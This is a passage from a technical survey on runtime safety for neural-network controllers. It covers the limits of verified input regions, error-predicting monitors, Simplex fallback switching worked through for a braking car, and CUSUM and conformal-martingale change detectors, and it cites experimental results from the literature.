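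Verification can fail for different reasons around a single input. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) took an image of a handwritten 1 and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Marabou, the exact proof program from the shielding experiments, to try to rule out each of the nine wrong digits. It found counterexamples for three and reached the ten-minute limit for the other six. More computing time might turn those six timeouts into proofs or further counterexamples. A counterexample shows only that the region contains at least one bad input, and the network may handle most of the region correctly.

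For images, the missing property is the hardest of the three problems, because nobody can write a formula for what an image shows. Researchers therefore usually state a property only for small neighbourhoods of labelled images, so no property covers the images between those neighbourhoods.

### How much the proofs cover

The share of a space that a box covers shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. A box that covers 90% of each axis fills 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of a five-dimensional cube, but only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003% of a 100-dimensional one. To fill 90% of the 100-dimensional cube, it would have to cover 99.9% of each axis.

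The share of inputs that the check rejects can differ greatly from these percentages, because real inputs are not spread evenly. Suppose that, on each of the 100 axes, only one reading in 10,000 falls outside the 90% that the box covers. Then at most 100 × 1/10,000 = 1% of inputs lie outside the box, so 0.003% of the volume contains at least 99% of the inputs. By contrast, the car's three boxes fill about a fifth of the operating domain, but a car that usually drives at 22 m/s would spend most of its time outside them. Engineers should therefore measure coverage as the share of recorded inputs that lie in V.

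For images, stored neighbourhoods of the training examples do badly even by this measure. Geng and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel. The largest radius in the 2021 edition of an annual competition for proof programs was 0.05. For every digit, even the two most similar images are significantly further apart than that, so verified neighbourhoods of this size around all the training images would contain none of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) gives an example of an image whose closest match among 6,000 training images of the same digit is 0.5294 away, while a change of 0.2 is enough to cause a wrong answer. A faster proof program would not help, because any neighbourhood large enough to connect the two images contains inputs that get a wrong answer.

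A more stable network might allow larger neighbourhoods. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how much room there is between classes, again by the largest difference in any one value:

| Images | Usual radius in robustness experiments | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
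| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

The last column shows that the usual radii are well below what the data would allow, although the nearest training image of any class may be closer than the distance listed. Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the closest member is correct everywhere within r of every image. This is because a change of up to r leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from every other class.

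In MNIST, training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, which gives r ≈ 0.37. This is far more than the usual 0.1 but less than the 0.5294 in the example above, so even these larger neighbourhoods would not connect that pair of images.

The margin test of Tobler and colleagues uses straight-line distance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest such distances between classes in samples of 10,000 images, which are 3.03 for MNIST and 3.61 for CIFAR-10. The certified radii are much smaller, at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues could still certify most of the MNIST test images because they centred each proof on the image under test, so they did not need a training image nearby.

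Geng and colleagues covered more inputs by defining a region by the network's activations. They recorded which units were active in at least 99% of the training images of a 1, and which were inactive in at least 99%. They used Marabou to prove that the network answers "1" for every possible input with this pattern. The pattern occurs in 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and in none of the 8,865 test images of other digits. A looser pattern, using only the activations shared by all the training images of a 1, covers 1,124 of the 1,135. But it also covers eight test images of other digits, and the network gives wrong answers for some inputs that match it.

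The proof adds less at runtime than the 84% suggests. It guarantees that the network answers "1", which the program already has from the network's output, but not that the image shows a 1. The evidence for that is statistical, namely that none of the matching test images shows another digit.

### Rejecting wrong predictions instead of novel inputs

If no proof covers an input, a monitor can still try to predict whether the network's answer is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how many wrong answers a perfect novelty detector would catch. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with each of nine sets of novel ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 test cases. They knew which set each image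 came from, so they could simulate the perfect detector.

When the novel images showed new classes, this detector caught less than 93% of the wrong answers in the median case. It missed the rest because they occurred on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the novel images were altered images or attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers on them. For example, one network still classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after a moderate increase in brightness, compared with 94% of the originals.

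These results depend on how many novel images the test contains, and novel inputs may be much rarer in operation. The same network was wrong on 6.3% of the original images. If one input in 1,000 shows a new class, a million inputs would produce 1,000 errors on novel inputs and about 63,000 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch less than 2% of these errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting novelty were not always the best at detecting errors. For instance, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but not of novel images. Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions.

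Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did so in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, outlined it inaccurately or marked something else. They tried three monitors:

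- An operating-domain monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal approach.
- A novelty monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- An activation monitor stores boxes around the activations from correct detections in training.

The first two columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last column follows from the reported results by arithmetic.

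| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halve the number of wrong answers that the system accepts, mainly because they reject 41% of all images. Accepted wrong answers fall to 10.5% of all images, but rejecting 41% of images at random would already lower them to 12.0%. An accepted answer is therefore only slightly more reliable than an answer from the unmonitored network. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

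The novelty monitor was better at catching errors on artificially corrupted images. With mild noise it caught all of them, but it also rejected nearly all of the 68% of images that the network had handled correctly. The activation monitor caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise.

Training a monitor on examples of failure gave a larger improvement. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a detector that looks for people in photographs. They labelled each training image by whether the detector had found everyone in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and learns to make the two agree when the detector succeeds and differ when it fails. They set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of the images in which the detector finds everyone.

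| Monitor | People found in accepted images, ordinary photographs | The same, average over six unfamiliar styles and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three novelty scores from the detector's features | 65.1% to 65.5% | 29.8% to 32.8% |
| Monitor trained on failures, DINO features only | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Monitor trained on failures, both networks | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores barely helped, because most failures there have little to do with novelty. The trained monitor helped much more, although the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images it accepted. On the unfamiliar images, which include sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the monitor's advantage mostly disappeared. Zimmermann and colleagues state in their conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on both familiar and novel images, but their results do not support this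 figure for the novel ones. The monitor also requires a large set of labelled failures and a second large network at runtime, and the researchers did not measure the delay this network adds.

### What to do with an unproved input

The safest response is to reject every input outside V. This preserves the guarantee without assumptions about the data, but the fallback may have to run very often, as it would for the 54% of CIFAR-10 images that fail the margin test.

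Engineers can instead accept some unproved inputs on statistical evidence. This suits familiar inputs because recordings contain many of them. If n independent inputs from a region produce no failure, engineers can be 95% sure that the failure rate there is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05. To show a rate below one in a million, they need three million inputs without a failure. For the car, this takes at least 83 hours of driving within the region, and more in practice because successive readings are similar. Engineers must collect the evidence separately for each region, since an average over all drives could hide the failures at 22 m/s. The evidence applies only under the test conditions and doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for a rare failure.

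A monitor can also predict directly whether the system is about to become unsafe, without checking whether the input is familiar or verified. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced motions that were very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the network still kept the pole upright, so a novelty detector would have raised false alarms.

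Their monitor, which they tested on simulated cars, works as follows:

1. From the last five positions, predict the next five.
2. Calculate the predicted safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance.
3. Raise an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error.
4. Once the true positions are known, compare the actual error with C and adjust C.

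The adjustment uses adaptive conformal prediction, which does not assume exchangeability. C is the value that a share 1 − δₜ of past errors did not exceed, and δₜ changes at each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error above C lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to make C larger. Any other error raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one error in ten exceeds C. Over T steps, the share of errors above C is at most 0.1 + 21/T, however the inputs change.

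This guarantee covers a long-run average. In a run of 200 steps, it allows 41 errors above C, which could all occur just before a collision. For a small racing car with 5 of its 21 distance measurements missing, the monitor at first predicted only 56% of the safety violations. This rose to 94% after the researchers retrained the predictor on data from the same fault, so the 94% figure does not apply to a first encounter with the fault. With up to five other vehicles on a track, the retrained monitor caught 98% of the violations, but about four in ten alarms were false.

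Direct monitoring also requires a safety rule that engineers can write as a formula, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. It is therefore a reasonable way to check a controller. It cannot replace a check on a camera network that detects the obstacles, because the monitor would have to take their positions from that same network.

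## Switching to a verified fallback controller

The Simplex architecture is designed to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Today the algorithm with the extra features is often a neural network.

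### Why switching in time is enough

Let xₜ be the state at the start of control period t, and suppose that the action uₜ takes the system to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Let β(x) be the fallback's action in state x. The safety argument uses three nested sets:

- The safe set S contains the states that violate no safety requirement.
- The recoverable set R is a part of S that the system never leaves under the fallback. If x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is in R too.
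- The trigger set T contains the states in R from which every action that the machine can carry out leads to a state in R.

The monitor uses the learned controller when the state is in T and the fallback otherwise. If a period starts in T, the learned controller acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of T. If a period starts in R but outside T, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of R. So a system that starts in R begins every period in R, which lies inside S. A physical system also moves between control times, so both definitions must require that the state stays in S throughout the period.

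This proof holds however the learned controller picks its actions, even if they are random or chosen by an attacker. Simplex therefore needs no certificate for the network and no verified region V. Engineers instead have to prove a property of the fallback, which is usually far simpler, and their model f has to be right. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so the original design may no longer work. The proof also assumes that the monitor receives the exact state, so measurement errors require extra margins.

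### The switching distance for the car

For the car, S is d ≥ 0 and R is d ≥ v²/10, so the fallback needs 40 m at 20 m/s. Suppose the engine can accelerate the car by at most 2 m/s². In one control period of 0.1 s, the car could then cover

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reach 20.2 m/s, from which the fallback needs 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m. The gap at the start of the period must therefore be at least 40.80 + 2.01 ≈ 42.8 m, and the monitor has to switch at that distance. The same calculation for any speed v gives the trigger set:

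d ≥ v²/10 + 0.14v + 0.014.

A monitor that switched only at the boundary of R would switch too late. The fallback can still stop the car from 51 m and 22 m/s, but the monitor would accept that reading, and the network could then cause the collision described in the first section.

A car that does not speed up needs 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a proof that u ≤ 0 near the switching point would let the network keep control for another 0.8 m. But the three boxes in V do not extend that close to the obstacle. All of V lies in T, so for this car the Simplex monitor accepts every state that the region check accepts, and others too.

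### Testing the input, the state or the action

A monitor can test the network's input, the physical system's state or the network's proposed action. For the car, the input and the state are the same two numbers, but the tests still differ. The input test checks whether a proof about the network covers these numbers. The state test checks whether the fallback could recover after any action the network might propose, while the action test checks only the action it did propose.

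| Reading and proposed action | Input test (is it in V?) | State test (is it in T?) | Action test (is the next state in R?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 18 m/s, u = +2 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 35 m, 17 m/s, u = −4 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 51 m, 22 m/s, u = 0 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 51 m, 22 m/s, u = +2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the last row, all three tests prevent the collision that a monitor at the boundary of R would allow.

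The action test interrupts the network least, but it has to wait for the network's output. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lists three ways to build the switching condition. Engineers can shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one period, which gives a state test. They can also simulate the proposed action for one period or, if the model is uncertain, compute all the states the action could lead to.

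The input test is still useful when a camera network supplies the state, because the other two tests then rely on that network's estimates.

### An action monitor derived from a proof

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* describes how to derive an action test from a safety proof, using the example of a car that follows another in a single lane.

1. Engineers write a model of how both cars move. They add a rule that allows the controller any acceleration that satisfies a safety condition and makes it brake otherwise.
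2. In KeYmaera X, a proof program for systems that combine software with physical motion, they prove that no controller that obeys the rule ever causes a collision, however long the drive lasts.
3. A method called ModelPlex turns the rule into a formula about the measured values and the proposed action.
4. At runtime, the monitor evaluates the formula, and the fallback brakes if the action fails.

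The safety condition assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the following car manages only its guaranteed minimum braking b. If the following car would not stop before the next check, the condition adds a correction to its stopping distance:

(a/b + 1)(aτ²/2 + τv),

where a is the proposed acceleration and τ is the longest time between checks. With a = 2, b = 5, τ = 0.1 and v = 20, the correction is 1.4 × 2.01 = 2.81 m. Added to the 40 m that the fallback needs, this again gives 42.8 m.

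The researchers trained a network in a traffic simulator where cars ahead rarely brake hard. They tested it behind a car that makes an emergency stop, with the controlled car's braking limited to the guaranteed minimum. Without a monitor, the network caused a collision in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started in a state from which braking could have prevented one. With the monitor, there were no collisions. There were also none with a variant that chooses the permitted action the network ranks highest instead of always braking.

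A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no collisions in 1,000 test runs. But a proof program found 11,059 input regions that violated the safety condition, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 collisions in ordinary traffic. The monitor checks every action, so it does not depend on finding such regions beforehand.

The guarantee covers the model, and the simulator did not always match it. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action lowers a target speed, so the car can accelerate if the new target is still above its current speed. The researchers had to change this setting before their condition applied. In 221 simulations of the second network's failures, the car would have crashed even with full braking, an outcome the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. The tested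 monitor was also an ordinary Python program, although a tool exists that generates formally verified code for such monitors.

### Deriving the condition from a barrier function

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from a barrier function h for the system under the fallback. As in the satellite experiment, a system that starts with h > 0 never becomes unsafe, so all these states are recoverable. The monitor has to predict h one control period η ahead, which it does with a Taylor series:

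ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ḣ(x, u)η + ḧ(x, u)η²/2 + …

The dots above h stand for rates of change under the action u. The engineers cut the series off after a few terms and compute an upper bound λ(u) on the resulting error. The monitor switches if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0. Since λ(u) is valid only while the state variables stay within stated operating limits, the monitor also switches if the state could cross one of them during the period.

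For the car, h = d − v²/10 and ḣ = −v(1 + u/5). At 20 m/s with u = 2, h falls by 28 m per second, or 2.8 m in one 0.1 s period. Keeping only the first-order term of the Taylor series introduces an error of at most 0.014 m. The monitor therefore switches when d − 40 ≤ 2.814, which again gives a switching distance of about 42.8 m.

The calculation is fast because the engineers work out the formulas beforehand, but it predicts h only at the end of the period. If h can dip below zero and recover within one period, the monitor must also check the values in between.

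Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where a neural network controls the voltage from solar panels. The voltage must stay within 3% of 480 V, so the upper limit is 494.4 V. To measure how early the monitor switches, they used a controller that keeps raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 492.1 V on average, about three control periods before the voltage would have passed the limit. This is only slightly earlier than an ideal monitor, which would wait until the last period.

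Keeping the network in control brought the voltage to its target faster. In the simplest grid layout, this took 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the fallback. The proof uses a simplified model of the grid, whose voltages differed from those of the detailed simulation by up to 0.21%. The proof doesn't account for this difference, though it is smaller than the 0.46% gap between the average switching voltage and the limit.

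### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original design, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. Phan and colleagues let the monitor return control automatically. Returning control as soon as the state is back in T might make the two controllers alternate rapidly, so the condition for returning has to be stricter. At their simulated rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next state would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle, and the network gets control back only when the distance is at least 0.81 m. In other tests, the monitor simulates the network for several steps and returns control if the network would not trigger another switch.

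The condition for returning control to the network must guarantee that the network's first action is safe. Damare and colleagues use only a rough estimate, and their switching rule does not test the network's action in the period when control returns. Engineers who adopt their design should add this test.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the fallback is in charge. The network continues to propose actions, and a program simulates each one for a single step and penalises those that lead out of R. In 10,000 runs with the rover, the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one training update. The researchers then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points:

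| Training updates | Runs in which a monitor would have switched | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 70,974 | 8 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for three million steps helped less, presumably because few of those steps came from situations where the network failed. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the gain may be smaller in new surroundings.

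In a second simulation, the network controls an insulin pump for a patient with diabetes. The fallback turns the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The researchers had deliberately undertrained this network, so the result is weak evidence of how much a well-trained one would improve.

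The penalty for unsafe actions was essential. In a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues also trained networks without it, replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and using only the replacement for learning. These networks output an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. A monitor that corrects a network during training without penalizing it can leave the network dependent on the monitor.

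Unlike stored verified regions, the Simplex proof remains valid after retraining, because it never refers to the network's weights.

### Two deep-learning systems on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems with state monitors. In the first, a small neural network balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the monitor computes

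q = xᵀPx,

where the researchers chose the matrix P so that the fallback should be able to recover any state with q < 1. The fallback takes over when q reaches 1 and returns control when q falls below 0.1. Computing q takes less than 0.4 µs. The whole control loop, including the network, took up to 3.98 ms, which barely fits into the control period of 4 ms.

This monitor switches at the boundary of its estimate of R, which would be too late if the estimate were exact. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because time was short and the true recoverable set is much larger than their estimate, and they saw no failures in their experiments. The unused part of the recoverable set may well have provided enough margin, but they did not prove this. Their evidence for the estimate comes from simulations at its boundary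 with slightly varied models, which they say cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The second system is a rover that drives down a corridor with a laser scanner and a camera. As obstacles or walls get closer, the monitor limits the speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. In the closest zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms control period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still finished the course without a collision. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't establish a failure rate. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor, and kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops, so the rover has no proved recoverable set.

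Both systems run the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, on the same chip. This separation helps justify the Simplex proof's assumption that the monitor and fallback run on time even if the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over. The pendulum's monitor also checks whether the network's outputs arrive on time.

### Safe regions built at runtime

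A recoverable set computed in advance usually has to hold in all conditions, such as every bend a path might contain, which makes it small. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) instead replaces the advance proof about the fallback with runtime checks, so engineers can use fallbacks that are too complex to verify. But such checks may not finish within a control period.

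In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the proofs in advance and only combine the results at runtime. Their robot must stay within 1 m of a path.

1. Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges. It also divides the robot's states, which consist of its distance from the path and its heading error, into cells.
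2. For each range of curvature, the program looks for cells from which the fallback provably brings the robot back without leaving the 1 m limit.
3. At runtime, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the cells that have a proof for all of them.
4. It predicts the state that the network's action will lead to, and accepts the action if this state lies in one of the remaining cells.

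On a gentle bend, the monitor can ignore the proofs for sharp bends, so more cells remain. The robot has two fallbacks, and the monitor accepts an action if either could recover. The slower fallback can recover from more states, while the faster one usually returns the robot to the path sooner.

In 4,000 simulated runs with an exact model, the researchers reversed the steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. With both fallbacks, the monitor let the main controller stray up to 0.706 m before switching, compared with 0.601 m and 0.656 m with only one. These runs used a prediction of one control period, or 0.05 s, as the theory requires. With wheel slip or on a real robot, this was not enough:

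| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation, simulation with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Safety violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | None in 70 interventions |

The proofs use a model without wheel slip or motor delays, so the real robot does not respond as the monitor predicts. Predicting further ahead compensates by making the monitor switch earlier, but the researchers chose the prediction length by experiment, so the evidence for the real robot is statistical. If the interventions were independent, 70 without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of interventions lead to a violation. Jäger and colleagues suggest including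 slip and delays in the proofs, which could replace tuning the prediction length by experiment.

The estimate of the curvature ahead can also be wrong. The real robot averages over many points of the path to suppress noise, which can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is. The monitor may then keep cells from which the fallback cannot recover.

The researchers also tested the monitor with a neural network that had learned to steer from a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 s ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, and no intervention lasted longer than 1.05 s. Across the earlier tests on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms to decide, out of a 50 ms control period. The longest time is about 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the difference.

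## How long a detector takes to notice a change

The monitors in the last section decide within one control period because each tests a condition on the current state or action. Some dangers appear only as a change in the statistics of the inputs, for example when fog forms or a camera slips out of alignment. A detector usually needs several readings to distinguish such a change from random variation. The car keeps moving while the detector collects them, and the alarm comes too late if the car has already left the recoverable set.

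### Why one frame is weak evidence

Suppose the car's novelty score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary conditions, and fog raises the mean to 1. The two distributions overlap heavily. Scores above 1.5 are common in fog, but they also occur in about 7% of ordinary frames.

Suppose also that the engineers accept one false alarm per million frames, or about one every 28 hours at ten frames a second. A test that looks at each frame separately needs a threshold of 4.75. In fog, only about one frame in 11,500 exceeds this threshold, so the average wait for an alarm is 19 minutes. A lower threshold shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real‐time out‐of‐distribution detection in cyber‐physical systems with learning‐enabled components*, give this as their reason for combining several inputs before raising an alarm.

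### The CUSUM test

The standard way to combine readings is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which Page published in 1954. Let f be the probability density of the score before the change and g the density after it. The program starts with W₀ = 0 and updates a running sum after each score xₜ:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log(g(xₜ)/f(xₜ))).

The detector raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. The logarithm is positive if the score is more likely after the change than before it. In the fog example it equals xₜ − 0.5, so the scores 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. Without the reset at zero, a long drive without fog would build up a large negative sum that scores from later fog would have to cancel before Wₜ could reach b.

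The threshold b controls the mean time between false alarms. In ordinary conditions, a sum that starts at zero reaches b before falling back to zero with probability at most e⁻ᵇ. Each attempt takes at least one step, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ steps. Setting b = log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 makes that mean at least a million steps.

After the change, the sum grows by an average of D per step, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the mean of log(g(x)/f(x)) over scores x drawn from g. The sum therefore takes about b/D steps to reach the threshold b. For the fog, D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 nats per step, using natural logarithms.

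Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better. He measured a test by its average delay under the least favourable timing of the change and the least favourable readings before it. If the mean time to a false alarm is at least γ steps, the lowest achievable value of this delay is approximately

log γ / D,

and the approximation improves as γ grows. CUSUM achieves it.

### The distance travelled before the alarm

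For the car, the delay is 13.8/0.5, or about 28 steps (2.8 s). If the network stops braking as soon as the fog begins, the car travels about 55 m at a constant 20 m/s before the alarm, then needs another 40 m to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 95 m when the fog begins. The longest gap in box A is 80 m, so no state in the verified region at this speed leaves enough room.

Lorden's formula is approximate at γ = 10⁶. A finer approximation for normal scores gives a threshold of 12 and a delay of 24 steps, or 48 m, which doesn't change the conclusion. Both delays are averages, and individual delays vary with a standard deviation of about 10 steps. An engineer who has to guarantee a stopping distance needs to plan for a longer delay than the average.

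The next table shows the results of Lorden's formula for other false-alarm rates and for a stronger change, in which fog raises the mean score to 2 and D is 2 nats.

| Mean time between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats | Distance at 20 m/s | Delay at 2 nats | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (100 s) | 14 steps | 28 m | 3.5 steps | 7 m |
| 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | 18 steps | 37 m | 4.6 steps | 9 m |
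| 1 million steps (28 hours) | 28 steps | 55 m | 6.9 steps | 14 m |
| 100 million steps (116 days) | 37 steps | 74 m | 9.2 steps | 18 m |

Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only slightly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A score that better separates fog from clear weather shortens it much more, because doubling the shift in the mean quadruples D.

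All these figures assume independent readings. Successive camera frames are not independent, so doubling the frame rate will not halve the delay.

### CUSUM on prediction errors

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to a network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. Their score is the distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual paths. In recorded traffic from several datasets, they altered one frame of a vehicle's past movement slightly enough that the motion still looked ordinary to a person. They modelled the errors before and after the change as mixtures of normal distributions. They report that CUSUM detected the change 95% faster than classical sequential methods, with minimal false alarms.

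A percentage improvement doesn't show whether a car could stop in time. Using prediction error as the score also adds a delay, because the detector can't compute the error until the vehicle has moved. If the network predicts 3 s ahead, the full error is available only 3 s later, and CUSUM then needs several such errors.

CUSUM also requires both densities, and Guo and colleagues tested it with complete, partial and no knowledge of them. In the fog example, suppose the engineers designed the test for a mean score of 1, but a lighter fog raises the mean only to 0.4. The sum falls by 0.1 per step on average, and an alarm takes roughly 800 steps, or 80 s. An error in f is worse. If ordinary scores at dusk average 0.6 instead of 0, the sum rises in clear weather and causes a false alarm about every 10 s.

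### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale needs neither density. The program computes a conformal p-value for each new score by comparing that score with all earlier scores in the stream instead of a fixed calibration set. If the readings are exchangeable and the program breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The program then bets against uniformity. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by h(p), where h is a nonnegative function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. With h(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85), for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.27. While nothing changes, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. A process with this property is a martingale, and Ville's inequality limits how high a nonnegative one can climb:

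P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A detector that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the car drives. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

The weakness is that the capital shrinks in ordinary conditions. With the function above, its logarithm falls by about 1.05 per reading on average, so after 2,000 ordinary readings the capital is around e⁻²¹⁰⁰. After a change, the capital has to recover this loss before the detector can raise an alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay can grow in proportion to the number of readings before the change.

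Their remedy, from September 2026, is to start a new bet at every reading and add up the weighted capitals. The weights determine the guarantee:

- If the weights add up to at most 1, an alarm at 1/α has at most a chance α of ever being false. For a change after T readings, the delay approaches log T / D.
- If every weight is 1, an alarm at γ gives a mean time to a false alarm of at least γ. The delay approaches log γ / D, as for CUSUM.

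The version with equal weights also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m readings to m/γ. With γ = 10⁶, the limit is 3.6% for an hour's drive of 36,000 readings. A high mean time to a false alarm would not ensure this on its own, because a detector can raise false alarms early in many runs and still have a high mean if its other runs last long enough.

In both cases, no detector with a comparable guarantee has a smaller leading term, even if it knows the two distributions. But the proof assumes that the readings are independent, that there is one abrupt change between two fixed distributions, and that D is positive and finite. It also assumes that the change comes late, after many more readings than log γ. D is defined for the score, so if the score discards information from the image, D is smaller and the delay is longer.

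The optimal version learns during operation which p-values to bet on. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated only a simpler version, which uses the fixed function h above. They used normally distributed readings whose mean rises from 0 to 1.2, and set α = 5%. Each row summarises up to 50 runs, and each run had five times as many readings after the change as before it.

| Readings before the change | Changes detected, single bet | Changes detected, with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
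|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | No alarm |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 readings |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 readings |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 readings |

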